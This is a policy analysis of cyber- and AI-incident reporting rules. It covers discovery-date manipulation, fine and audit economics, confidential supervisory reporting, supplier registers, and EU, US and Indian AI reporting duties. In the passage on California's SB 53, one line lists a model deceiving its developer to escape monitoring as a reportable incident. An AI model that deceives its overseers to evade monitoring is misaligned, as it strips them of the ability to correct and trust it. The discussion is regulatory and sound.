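A notification deadline gives a company a reason to misstate when it discovered a breach. Suppose the limit is 45 days from discovery, and a company finds an intruder on 1 March but needs 60 days to investigate and repair the damage. If it gives 16 March as the date of discovery, it can send its notices on 30 April and appear to be on time, and outsiders have almost no way to check.

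Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined share sales by insiders around 250 material incidents between 2010 and 2021 for which companies had given a discovery date. These sales rose sharply from ten days before that date until the day before it, then returned to normal. The rise did not appear at similar companies that had never had an incident. Extra sales preceded 24% of the incidents and averaged about $1 million. The sellers avoided a loss of 4.8% over the next 180 days.

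The pattern was more common when the incident was severe and when the company faced a disclosure deadline. It was rarer at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. The suspicious companies also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, as one would expect if they had given themselves extra time.

None of this proves that a particular date was false. A security team may see a strange alert ten days before it can confirm a break-in, and the company could honestly report the later day as the discovery. An executive who sold shares in between would have behaved badly, but the date would not be a lie. But the method also misses companies that moved the date if their insiders didn't trade. The 24% is best read as a sign that the problem is common enough to matter.

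A shorter deadline would make companies more tempted to falsify the date from which it runs. A company that needs 60 days to investigate gains little from moving that date by two weeks if the deadline is 90 days, but a great deal if it is three days.

### What fine would make a company report?

Breaking these laws makes sense for a company that expects to get away with it. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, modelled this choice for laws under which companies report to an authority. A simple version of the condition is that a company reports only if

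C ≤ a × F + E.

C is the company's cost of reporting the breach, including lost customers and paperwork. F is the fine, and a is the chance that the authority audits the company and finds the breach. E is the expected cost of a leak, which is the chance that the news gets out anyway multiplied by the resulting cost.

If reporting costs $5 million, the chance of an audit is 10% and no leak is possible, then 5 ≤ 0.1 × F, so the fine F must be at least $50 million. If instead there is a 20% chance that a hacker reveals the breach, at a cost to the company of $10 million, the expected cost of a leak, E, is $2 million and a fine of $30 million is enough. Because the risk of a leak also gives companies a reason to report, the attacks least likely to leak need the largest fines.

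In their full model, Laube and Böhme leave out leaks and assume that a company caught by an audit bears the cost of exposure (C) as well as the fine (F). The condition becomes C ≤ a × (F + C), where a is the chance of an audit, and the necessary fine falls from $50 million to $45 million. Rearranged, the condition gives the audit chance needed for a given fine, a = C / (C + F).

| Fine | Audit chance needed if reporting costs $5 million |
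|---|---|
| $10,000 | 99.8% |
| $500,000 | 91% |
| $5 million | 50% |
| $45 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 4.8% |

When Romanosky and colleagues compared the state laws, Arizona and Arkansas capped penalties at $10,000 and Florida at $500,000, though many states set no maximum. Fines within those caps are too small to make a company with $5 million at stake comply, so such companies obeyed for some other reason, perhaps lawsuits or the fear of a leak. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Articles 33 and 34. For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, that is $100 million. Actual fines can be far smaller. Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for failing to report a breach promptly, according to a legal digest from Columbia Law School.

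If fines are low, the authority has to audit many companies. In Laube and Böhme's example, the fine equals the cost of reporting, so half of all companies need an audit. Germany had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, which would mean 40,000 audits.

Raising the fine instead would also punish companies that never noticed their breach, because auditors can't tell them from companies that hid one. Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of their breaches. If the fine were $45 million, an audited company that had missed its breach would lose $50 million, including the cost of exposure. With a 10% chance of an audit, this averages 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = $1 million per breach, all paid by companies that didn't know they had anything to report. The threat of a larger fine would also encourage companies to look harder for intruders, but the model holds their rate of detection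 fixed.

The law has to earn these costs back through warnings. In the model, a breach at one company can spread to another, and the authority uses the reports it receives to make spreading less likely. A mandate lowers total costs when:

- attacks spread easily between companies;
- reporting is cheap;
- the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice;
- companies detect most of their own breaches.

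Where these conditions are too weak, audits and fines cost more than the warnings save, so the regulator does better not to audit. But as long as reporting costs anything, firms won't report under a law without audits, however high the fine. Laube and Böhme are also doubtful about mandates in general, because nobody has good evidence on how useful authorities' advice is.

The paper's conclusion about the law depends partly on what its model counts. The model treats a fine as a loss to society, although the government receives the money, and leaves out any benefit to customers, which makes the law look worse than it is. It also leaves out the cost of carrying out the audits, which makes the law look better. The first condition, that attacks spread between companies, may be the most relevant to AI-enabled threats, because a flaw shared by thousands of companies is a very strong example of it.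 In the model, companies in that position may spend nothing on security until they face the threat of audits.

### Attacks that involve no personal data

Everything above concerns attacks on personal data. Notification laws apply to an AI-enabled theft of customers' records as they do to any other, but several of the threats most associated with AI need not involve such records.

| Incident | Typical US state law | GDPR |
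|---|---|---|
| AI agents copy customers' card numbers | Notice to customers | Report to the authority, and notice to customers if the risk is high |
| An intruder locks customers' records without copying them | Often nothing | Report, if losing access puts people at risk |
| An employee pays a fraudster after a deepfake call | Nothing | Nothing |
| An intruder shuts down a factory's machines | Nothing | Nothing |
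| A thief copies an AI model, source code or product designs | Nothing | Nothing, unless the files contain personal data |

In a deepfake payment fraud, the company loses money but its customers' data isn't taken. The fraudster uses the finance director's face and voice, which are personal data, but he may have copied them from a public video, in which case the company hasn't had a security breach as the GDPR defines it. This kind of fraud is also among the least likely to leak, so E in the reporting condition is close to zero. A law covering it would need heavy fines or frequent audits to have any effect.

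Sabotage can harm people more than a stolen card number does. It can disable a hospital's equipment or leave a manufacturer's customers without parts. Neither the state laws nor the GDPR requires the hospital or manufacturer to tell those patients or customers the cause unless the intruder also reaches personal records.

Someone who steals an AI model can try to remove its safeguards and use it to attack other companies. Those companies would want a warning, but breach-notification laws do not entitle them to one because the developer has not lost their data. The same is true of the developer's customers when an intruder steals source code and searches it for flaws that will affect them.

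AI also changes which data are dangerous. The early state definitions were written when a thief needed a number to open an account. A few hours of a manager's recorded calls, or ten years of their emails, could help a fraudster imitate the manager convincingly, even though they contain no passport number. The GDPR's wider definition covers them. Under a state law that still protects only a name combined with an official identifier or account number, a company could lose this material without having to notify anyone.

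Even where a duty applies, the notice need not mention AI. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to describe the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it involves, the likely consequences and the company's response. It doesn't require the company to say how the intruder worked. If the same AI agents attacked 300 companies, a data protection authority could receive 300 reports of stolen customer records without learning that AI was involved or that the attacks were connected.

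## When should firms report to a regulator in confidence?

When companies depend on one another, public news about one company's weakness can damage the rest. Securities filings and breach letters are meant to inform more people, but a company can instead report in confidence to a regulator, which acts on the details without publishing them. Economists have studied the choice between public and confidential reporting most closely for banks, because governments test banks and then have to decide whether to publish the results.

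### How publicity can harm a shared system

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve began running stress tests, which estimate whether each large bank has enough capital to survive a severe recession. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) favour publishing the results on balance but set out several ways this can backfire.

One reason for firms to report in confidence is that public disclosure can cause a bank run. A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones, so it can't repay all its depositors at once, and each depositor has to consider what the others will do as well as whether the bank is sound. When news is public, every depositor knows that the others have heard it too. Suppose a regulator publishes its estimate that a bank would need two weeks to restore its systems after an attack. A depositor who thinks the bank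 would cope may still withdraw her money because she expects others to do so. Goldstein and Sapra expect the worst overreactions where a bank has many small creditors and assets that are hard to sell.

Public disclosure can also stop firms from insuring each other, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose ten banks each suffer a run if their assets fall below 100. Five are worth 140 and five are worth 80, but nobody, including the banks, knows which. The average is 110, so they can agree to pool their assets, and all ten are safe. If a regulator publishes the values first, the strong banks won't pool with the weak ones, and the five weak banks suffer runs.

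In worse times, some public disclosure helps. Suppose four of the banks are worth 120, four are worth 80 and two are worth 40. The average is now 88, so pooling would leave all ten below 100 and no pool forms. If the regulator names only the two weakest, the other eight average exactly 100 and can protect one another. If it publishes every value, only the four strongest are safe. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model by Goldstein and Yaron Leitner in which the best policy in bad times is also to disclose only as much as is needed for the banks to insure one another.

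A pool of banks that promise to process one another's payments after an attack might break down if the regulator published which members had weak defences. But the other members would also push the weak ones to improve, and replacing old servers is much quicker than rebuilding a bank's capital.

### Contagion and frozen markets

Bad news about one company also makes people examine others more closely. Ahnert and Bertsch (2022), in *A Wake-Up Call Theory of Contagion*, study how a crisis in one place can spread by prompting investors to reassess risks elsewhere. If one bank announces that AI agents broke in through its payroll software, investors may sell shares in every bank that might use the same software. They may be right about some of those banks, but they will also sell shares in banks that don't use it.

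Alvarez and Barlevy (2021), in *Mandatory disclosure and financial contagion*, ask whether it can be right to force linked banks to reveal what they prefer to hide. A simplified example shows why the links matter. An attack has crippled one bank out of ten, and three others will fail because it owes them money. Lenders know that one bank was hit but not which, and they lend only if a bank has at least a 75% chance of being sound. Only six of the ten, or 60%, are sound, so nobody lends to any bank.

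A bank that proves it wasn't hit raises its chance of being sound to six in nine, or 67%, which is still too low for lenders. It can't prove that the banks that owe it money weren't hit, so it gains nothing by disclosing. If every bank has to disclose whether it was hit, lenders who know which banks are linked can identify the six sound ones and start lending again.

If the crippled bank would instead bring down only one other, eight banks in ten are sound, so lenders fund all of them without disclosure and a mandate wouldn't release any new lending. In Alvarez and Barlevy's basic model, mandatory disclosure also helps only when fear has frozen the market. Once they allow for managers who misbehave when nobody can see their losses, mandatory disclosure can help in ordinary times too.

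Companies that share a technology supplier resemble linked banks. A hospital, for example, can show that its own network is clean but not that its software vendor's is.

The case for secrecy is strongest for banks, payment companies and suppliers that many other firms rely on. Most companies don't face the risk of a run as banks do. Deere's customers, for example, won't return their tractors just because they hear that other customers might. Goldstein and Sapra also reject the common argument that firms should keep information secret because disclosure helps competitors, since rivals gain most of what the disclosing firm loses. Disclosure that helps attackers is different because society as a whole loses.

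The models imply that regulators should stay silent in good times and publish some information in bad ones, but this advice needs some adjustment for cyber risk. A company can fix its exposure only before an attack, so a regulator needs the facts in quiet times, when publishing them would do the least good. This supports collecting the facts in confidence early and publishing selectively in a crisis. Goldstein and Sapra add that a regulator who publishes bad news should announce a credible remedy with it, as the Federal Reserve did in its 2009 stress tests. For a software flaw, the remedy is usually a patch or an instruction to switch the program off.

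### Existing schemes compared

Governments have built confidential reporting into several industries. The table compares five schemes, two of them from the EU's overlapping rules on cybersecurity.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Protection | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting act (not yet in force) | About 316,000 organisations | Serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No release under freedom-of-information law; report not usable as evidence in enforcement | Anonymised findings |
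| EU's DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major technology incidents; a register of technology suppliers | 4 hours after judging an incident major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Officials' duty of secrecy | Yearly anonymised totals; names of critical suppliers |
| EU's NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Significant cyber incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | Reporting doesn't itself increase liability | Warnings where the public needs them |
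| US Form PF | Advisers to private funds | Funds' size, borrowing and lenders; sudden crises | Yearly or quarterly; 72 hours for some crises under a 2023 amendment | No release under freedom-of-information law | Industry totals |
| US aviation safety reporting | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Unsafe events and near misses | 10 days, to qualify for protection | Names removed; penalties waived for honest mistakes | Anonymised reports |

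#### The US act

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to comply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The government set a new target of September, but the rule didn't go to the White House for review until 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). So during Black October, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

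The proposal covers organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, that are too big to count as small businesses, and some categories of any size, such as hospitals. It would leave out many of the small companies that cheap automated attacks now reach. The final version may differ. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that CISA has not published it, and that companies still hoped to change its scope and deadlines, among other things.

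The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. The company doesn't have to decide first whether investors would care, so the clock should start earlier than the SEC's. The start time still depends on what the company says it believed and when.

Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that the protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or anything a company hands over under a subpoena. An agency couldn't use the report to prove that a company had neglected its servers, but it could investigate the servers and bring a case based on what it found.

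#### DORA and NIS2

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. A firm judges an incident by criteria such as how many clients it affects, how long it lasts and whether it costs more than €100,000, which is far less than most large banks would consider material. Repeated small incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause and together meet the criteria. Five break-ins through the same flaw could therefore trigger a report in the EU, whereas in the US reporting would depend on whether the company saw them as a related series with a material effect.

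NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers essential services in the rest of the economy. Companies must send a first warning within 24 hours. It can be very short, but they must state whether the incident may be malicious and whether it could spread across borders. The authority should reply within another 24 hours where possible, with advice if the company wants it. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them for being late.

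Both laws define an incident by harm to data, systems or the services that run on them. A deepfake call that persuades an employee to make a payment through a working system may fall outside both laws and the SEC's rule.

#### Form PF

Form PF comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily in markets that regulators couldn't see, so the SEC began using the form to collect data on the funds' positions, debts and main lenders. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that monitors systemic risk, can also use the data.

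The form covers exposure, and advisers file it whether or not anything has gone wrong. Researchers at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury later used the filings to study how hedge funds behaved in March 2020, when the market for US government debt seized up. The 2023 amendment also required large hedge funds to report urgently on events such as extreme losses or serious disruption to their operations, which could include a cyberattack on a supplier.

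#### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's because there was no channel for passing it on. This failure resembles the free-riding problem in models of information sharing, although here nobody had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

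The government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots didn't want to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA staff may phone the reporter with questions, then remove the identifying details and return the slip with the reporter's name. If the FAA finds out about the mistake another way, it still waives the penalty, provided the pilot reported within ten days and the act wasn't deliberate or criminal and didn't cause an accident. This protection goes further than the US cyber act, which protects only the report.

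Aviation safety reports come from individuals, so an airline's managers can't hold them back. Security staff who hide incidents from their superiors for fear of punishment might use a similar channel. One obstacle to copying the aviation system is that a report about a weak server contains information an attacker could use, while a pilot's report of a confusing instruction does not. Another is that pilots have a motive to report that a company's finance department lacks, because they share the danger.

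Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs. NASA uses them to find hazards.

### The register of suppliers

Most of these schemes require a report only after something goes wrong. DORA's register of suppliers applies all the time, which makes it the most useful of them for AI systems that many companies share. Every financial firm must list all its contracts for technology services and identify those that support critical functions. For those contracts, it must record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether there is an exit plan and what would happen if the service stopped. It must also name the important subcontractors behind the supplier.

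Suppose that 60 of a country's 100 payment companies use the same AI model to screen transactions. Fifteen rent it directly from the developer, and 45 use it through fraud-detection software bought from four vendors. Each company sees only its own contract, which looks ordinary. If attackers learn how to make the model approve fraudulent payments, or the developer's service fails, all 60 companies are affected at once. With incident reports alone, the regulator would learn of the problem only after it had happened. A register of direct contracts would identify 15 of the companies in advance, and a register that includes subcontractors would identify all 60.

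The register also requires a company to find out what it depends on. In October many organisations didn't know whether they ran PHP, and a company is even less likely to know which AI model runs inside a product it bought. An inventory like this lets the regulator see a concentration of dependence that no single firm can see, though it doesn't reveal how well a company defends itself.

One of the main things European authorities have learned from the registers so far is how poor companies' records were. In a 2024 trial, about 1,000 financial firms submitted draft registers, and only 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. Many of the faults were missing entries or missing company identifiers. Without the identifiers, a regulator can't tell when two banks have listed the same supplier under different names.

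Confidential reports can also show regulators which suppliers matter most. On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used the first full set of registers to name 19 critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the data-centre company Equinix. The authorities can now inspect these companies directly and recommend changes. The registers therefore led to action before a failure, which is hard to say of any filing under the SEC's cyber rule.

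No specialist AI developer was on the list, though several of the cloud companies sell access to AI models. Financial firms may not yet have depended on AI for critical work, or they may have done so without the register showing it. The form sorts services into 19 types, such as software licences and cloud platforms, but none is for AI models, so a bank that rents a model through a cloud company could enter it as an ordinary cloud service. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported that most of these authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how the industry uses AI. Since firms already fill in the form, adding a column to name any AI model behind a service would close much of this gap with little extra work.

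### Too many reports

Companies complain most often about having to report the same incident several times. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government, found in July 2026 that 80 of 117 federal cybersecurity regulations carried reporting requirements. CISA acknowledged in its proposal that the rule might duplicate some of 15 existing rules for financial firms. The GAO warned that the new act will make the problem worse unless agencies align their rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

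*CIRCIA Harmonization* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026) describes examples given by members of a panel that the GAO held that month. A single incident at a financial firm could require reports to the credit-union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours and to investors within four business days, each under its own definition of an incident. The panel had only six members, all from industry, but the rules themselves show the conflicts they described.

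Overlapping reporting duties are most burdensome in the first days of an attack, when the few people who write the reports are also needed to contain it. That burden doesn't justify leaving an authority without the information. Ampyx Cyber points out that US electricity companies can already use one Energy Department form to meet another regulator's rule. In the EU, DORA's reporting duties replace NIS2's for financial firms, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point through which a company could report once under several laws. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the US rule to existing requirements, though whether this worked won't be clear until the text is published.

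### Leaks from the agency

A regulator that holds records of thousands of companies' weaknesses is a tempting target for hackers. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system where chemical plants had filed assessments of their own security. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it had to warn the plants that their data might have been stolen.

Reports about AI could contain even more detail. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report should include when an attacker takes over a company's AI agent. The experts' list includes the agent's memory, its level of autonomy and the tools it used. Some of the experts warned that such reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system. An attacker might, for example, flood it with false reports during a real campaign.

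NASA's solution of deleting the names works for near misses because the lesson doesn't depend on who made the mistake. A supplier register is useless without names, but a regulator can limit what else it collects. To find where many banks depend on the same supplier, it needs to know which suppliers each bank relies on and can't replace, but not which of the bank's servers lack patches. A thief who stole the register would still learn which supplier to attack to disable the most banks. For the largest suppliers this is hardly a secret, and the EU already publishes their names.

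### Reports that nobody uses

Collecting reports is useful only if someone reads them. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) reported in September that CISA was still recruiting for hundreds of important posts while it finished the incident rule. If 5% of the 316,000 organisations reported once a year, CISA would receive about 43 reports a day, and a wave like October's would bring many more at once.

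An agency can also set its reporting threshold so high that it receives almost no reports. An industry standard requires US grid operators to report attacks on their most important systems. Ampyx Cyber notes that operators made 16 reports in the standard's first four years, none of which met the standard's definition of a reportable incident. There may have been few serious attacks, but a regulator can't learn much from 16 reports either way.

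In November 2026 CISA introduced a form to help analysts connect incidents that look separate. It records whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider and, in standard terms, what the intruder did. Mascellino notes that the agency didn't say whether companies will use this form under the new act. The categories he describes cover the attacker's methods, which are often the same for an AI agent and a human. A direct question about evidence of automation would help analysts notice that one set of agents had committed 300 thefts.

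The harder problem is that reports can arrive too late. In the earlier example, where AI agents break into 100 of 1,000 companies every hour, all of them would be breached well before a report at 72 hours, and 400 would be breached before a warning at four hours, as under DORA. Reports on these schedules are better suited to slower campaigns, and to working out afterwards which flaw or supplier the victims had in common. For the fastest attacks, a regulator needs to know in advance whom to call, and a supplier register would provide that information.

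### Investors left in the dark

Confidential reports don't help shareholders decide whether to sell, so they can't replace the SEC's disclosure rule, even though the banks seeking its repeal want them to.

Secrecy can also protect the regulator. Supervisors who know that a bank is weak may put off dealing with it, and publication makes this harder because outsiders can ask what they did. Goldstein and Sapra count this pressure among the benefits of disclosure. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued more strongly for disclosure in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, written in 2020, when the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a test based on the pandemic. They said that disclosure is the main purpose of a stress test, and that anything short of full transparency risks instability. This conflicts less than it seems to with Goldstein and Sapra's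 preference for industry totals, because the models favour disclosing something about individual banks in bad times such as 2020.

Publishing industry totals can also lead individual companies to reveal whether they are exposed, because a supplier register removes one of the main excuses for silence. Investors know that a company required to keep a register knows who its suppliers are. Suppose the regulator announces that 60 of 100 payment companies depend on one AI model, without naming them, and investors think this dependence lowers a company's value by 5. They lower each company's price by 3. The 40 that don't use the model can each recover the 3 by saying so, which gives attackers almost no useful information. Once they do, investors know that the remaining 60 depend on the model and lower their prices by the full 5.

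For payment companies this is probably a good result, since it gives the 60 a reason to line up a second supplier. But for banks that are prone to runs, even an anonymous total can identify the weak ones, so a regulator may want the replacement in place before it publishes the number.

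## Which reporting duties for AI exist, and whom do they leave out?

The confidential reporting schemes for cyber incidents mostly apply to companies that have been attacked, but they require little information about the part AI played. Several governments have also written reporting duties specifically for AI, and these mostly apply to companies that build or supply AI systems. An authority may therefore learn that a model has caused harm without hearing from the companies it harmed.

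The table compares four AI-specific reporting duties with India's general cyber rule. Only India's rule applies to a company because someone has attacked it.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
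| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, or the AI Office for some suppliers | Administrative fines |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
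| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| India's cyber rule | All companies and government bodies | 20 types of cyber incident | 6 hours | The national cyber response agency | Prison, a fine or both |

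### What developers must report

Article 55 has the widest reach of the four AI laws. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. So if criminals used a covered model to empty a company's bank account, the developer might have to report the theft if it found out and the loss counted as serious.

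The article sets no number of days, so a company can never clearly be late, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The code of practice sets deadlines for developers that sign it, and the European Commission says most of the relevant ones have. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also defines near misses, but developers have to report one only if they conclude that it has materially undermined their own case for the model's safety.

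Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, inspect models and fine developers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It has only about 35 enforcement staff to do this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Reporting a serious incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, though it is unclear whether that will hold in practice, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

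Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It formally began to apply in August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, but it has almost nothing to apply to yet because the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk shortly before. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys.

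SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it sets a much higher bar than the EU does. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The others are failures of control, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

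The hacking campaign of September 2026 breached about 100 companies. Their losses would have passed the $1 billion threshold only if they averaged more than $10 million per company and the developer treated the break-ins as one event. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and co-authors, who found that SB 53 has no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report near misses.

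New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The main difference in incident reporting is that New York's deadline is shorter.

The American fines are also small. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer with a turnover of $10 billion about $20 million in lost business. In Laube and Böhme's audit model of breach reporting, the developer reports only if the chance of discovery is high enough. That chance must be at least about 6% under the EU's maximum fine of $300 million, but 95% under a fine of $1 million. Other consequences, such as lawsuits or a loss of trust among governments, may matter more to developers than either fine.

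None of these four laws would have required Deere and Cummins, two of September's victims, to report anything, or given them a right to a warning. Each law requires the developer to report to a government, but none requires it to contact the companies that criminals attacked with its model. This matters because the developer often has the best evidence of what the attacker did.

### India's six-hour rule

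India's rule covers victims because it is a cyber rule rather than an AI law. *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued by the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cyber response agency, apply to companies, service providers, data centres and government organisations, with no exception for small ones. An organisation must report an incident by email, phone or fax within six hours of noticing it or being told about it.

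The rule also makes the company's account easier to check. Organisations must set their system clocks by official time servers or an equally accurate source, keep logs in India for 180 days, and submit them with the report. If a company claims to have noticed an intruder on Tuesday, CERT-In can search the logs for alarms from the previous week. This doesn't prove when a person read the alarms, but US companies that choose their own discovery date face no check this strict. CERT-In can also demand further information in close to real time, and every organisation must name a contact.

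India's 2022 directions list 20 types of incident that must be reported within six hours. AI-assisted exploitation isn't one of them, although Schwab and colleagues describe it as named there. The only entry on AI covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with the model a bank uses to spot fraud. Attacks that criminals carry out with AI still come under the rule because the list classifies incidents by what happened, not by how. Unauthorised access, for example, is reportable whether a person or a software agent gained it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also treats AI-related cyber incidents as subject to the six-hour limit.

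The list may also cover deepfake payment fraud, which the SEC's rule and both EU cyber laws can miss. It includes "identity theft, spoofing and phishing attacks" and incidents that affect digital payment systems. A cloned voice that persuades an employee to release a payment looks like spoofing even if nobody has broken into a system, though a lawyer might argue that the entry covers only technical spoofing, such as a forged email address.

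In its AI advisory of 26 April 2026, CERT-In asks organisations to prepare for several simultaneous attacks. The advisory has less legal force than the 2022 rule, but Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) reports that CERT-In has previously made companies show that they were following its advisories. The law firm also warns that one attack can trigger duties to CERT-In, an industry regulator and customers at the same time, and that many companies' response plans are still based on having days to respond.

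CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) followed in May. It repeats the six-hour duty and suggests how quickly to repair flaws:

- within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing or vital system;
- within a day for other critical flaws that outsiders can reach;
- within three days for critical flaws in valuable internal systems;
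- within five days for other severe flaws.

It also recommends that organisations keep an inventory of the software and AI models they depend on. All of this concerns exposure, but the reporting duty covers only incidents, so a company that takes three weeks to repair a flaw has nothing to report until someone probes or exploits it.

#### What is known about results

CERT-In recorded 2.04 million incidents in 2024, up from 1.39 million in 2022, the year the rule took effect. The agency estimates that there are about twice as many unreported cases as reported ones, according to ThePrint's *Cyber fraud on the rise* (2026). The basis for that estimate is unclear, and the rise since 2022 could reflect more attacks, more reporting or better detection.

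India's official totals for cyber incidents in banking and health care are weak evidence of whether companies obey the reporting rule, because they count incidents that CERT-In detected. They also don't count attacks that used AI separately. Outlook Money's *Banking and Healthcare Sectors Saw Over 9.7 Lakh Cyber Incidents* ("9.7 lakh" is 970,000) gives the figures that the government reported to parliament, which were 604,588 incidents in 2025 and 367,462 in the first half of 2026, a rate about 22% higher. About 85% of the incidents were scans and probes, which look for weak points but don't necessarily get in. Targeted intrusion campaigns against banks didn't increase, with 39 in 2025 and 17 in the following six months. Easier automated probing would produce this pattern, but so would better sensors.

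The volume of incidents is itself a problem. Two million a year is about 5,600 a day, although software can handle most scans. In March 2026, a parliamentary committee found that CERT-In was acutely short of staff. The government had approved 214 more posts but gave no date for filling them.

The penalty seems unlikely to be why companies comply, if they do. A company that ignored the rule in 2022 risked a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, then about $1,300, according to Mondaq's *An Overview on the CERT-In Cyber Security Directions 2022*, though the law also allowed prison. For a large company, the risk of a manager going to prison would matter more than the fine.

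### Twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer at the technical frontier, which excludes the US and China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Ten of the jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and South Africa, have no such provision of their own. France and Germany are also among the ten, but EU law applies there directly.

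The researchers argue that a reporting duty works only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, how long the company has and what happens if it doesn't comply. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report harm from generative AI within 72 hours. Nineteen set no consequence, and only EU law imposes fines.

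India is the only jurisdiction in the survey where the lack of a penalty is deliberate. Its AI guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without risking punishment, and a committee advising its central bank wants financial regulators to be tolerant of firms that report in good faith. India's cyber rule, by contrast, carries possible prison sentences. NASA's aviation scheme suggests that reporting without punishment can reveal mistakes that people would otherwise hide, but that it can't show how common they are.

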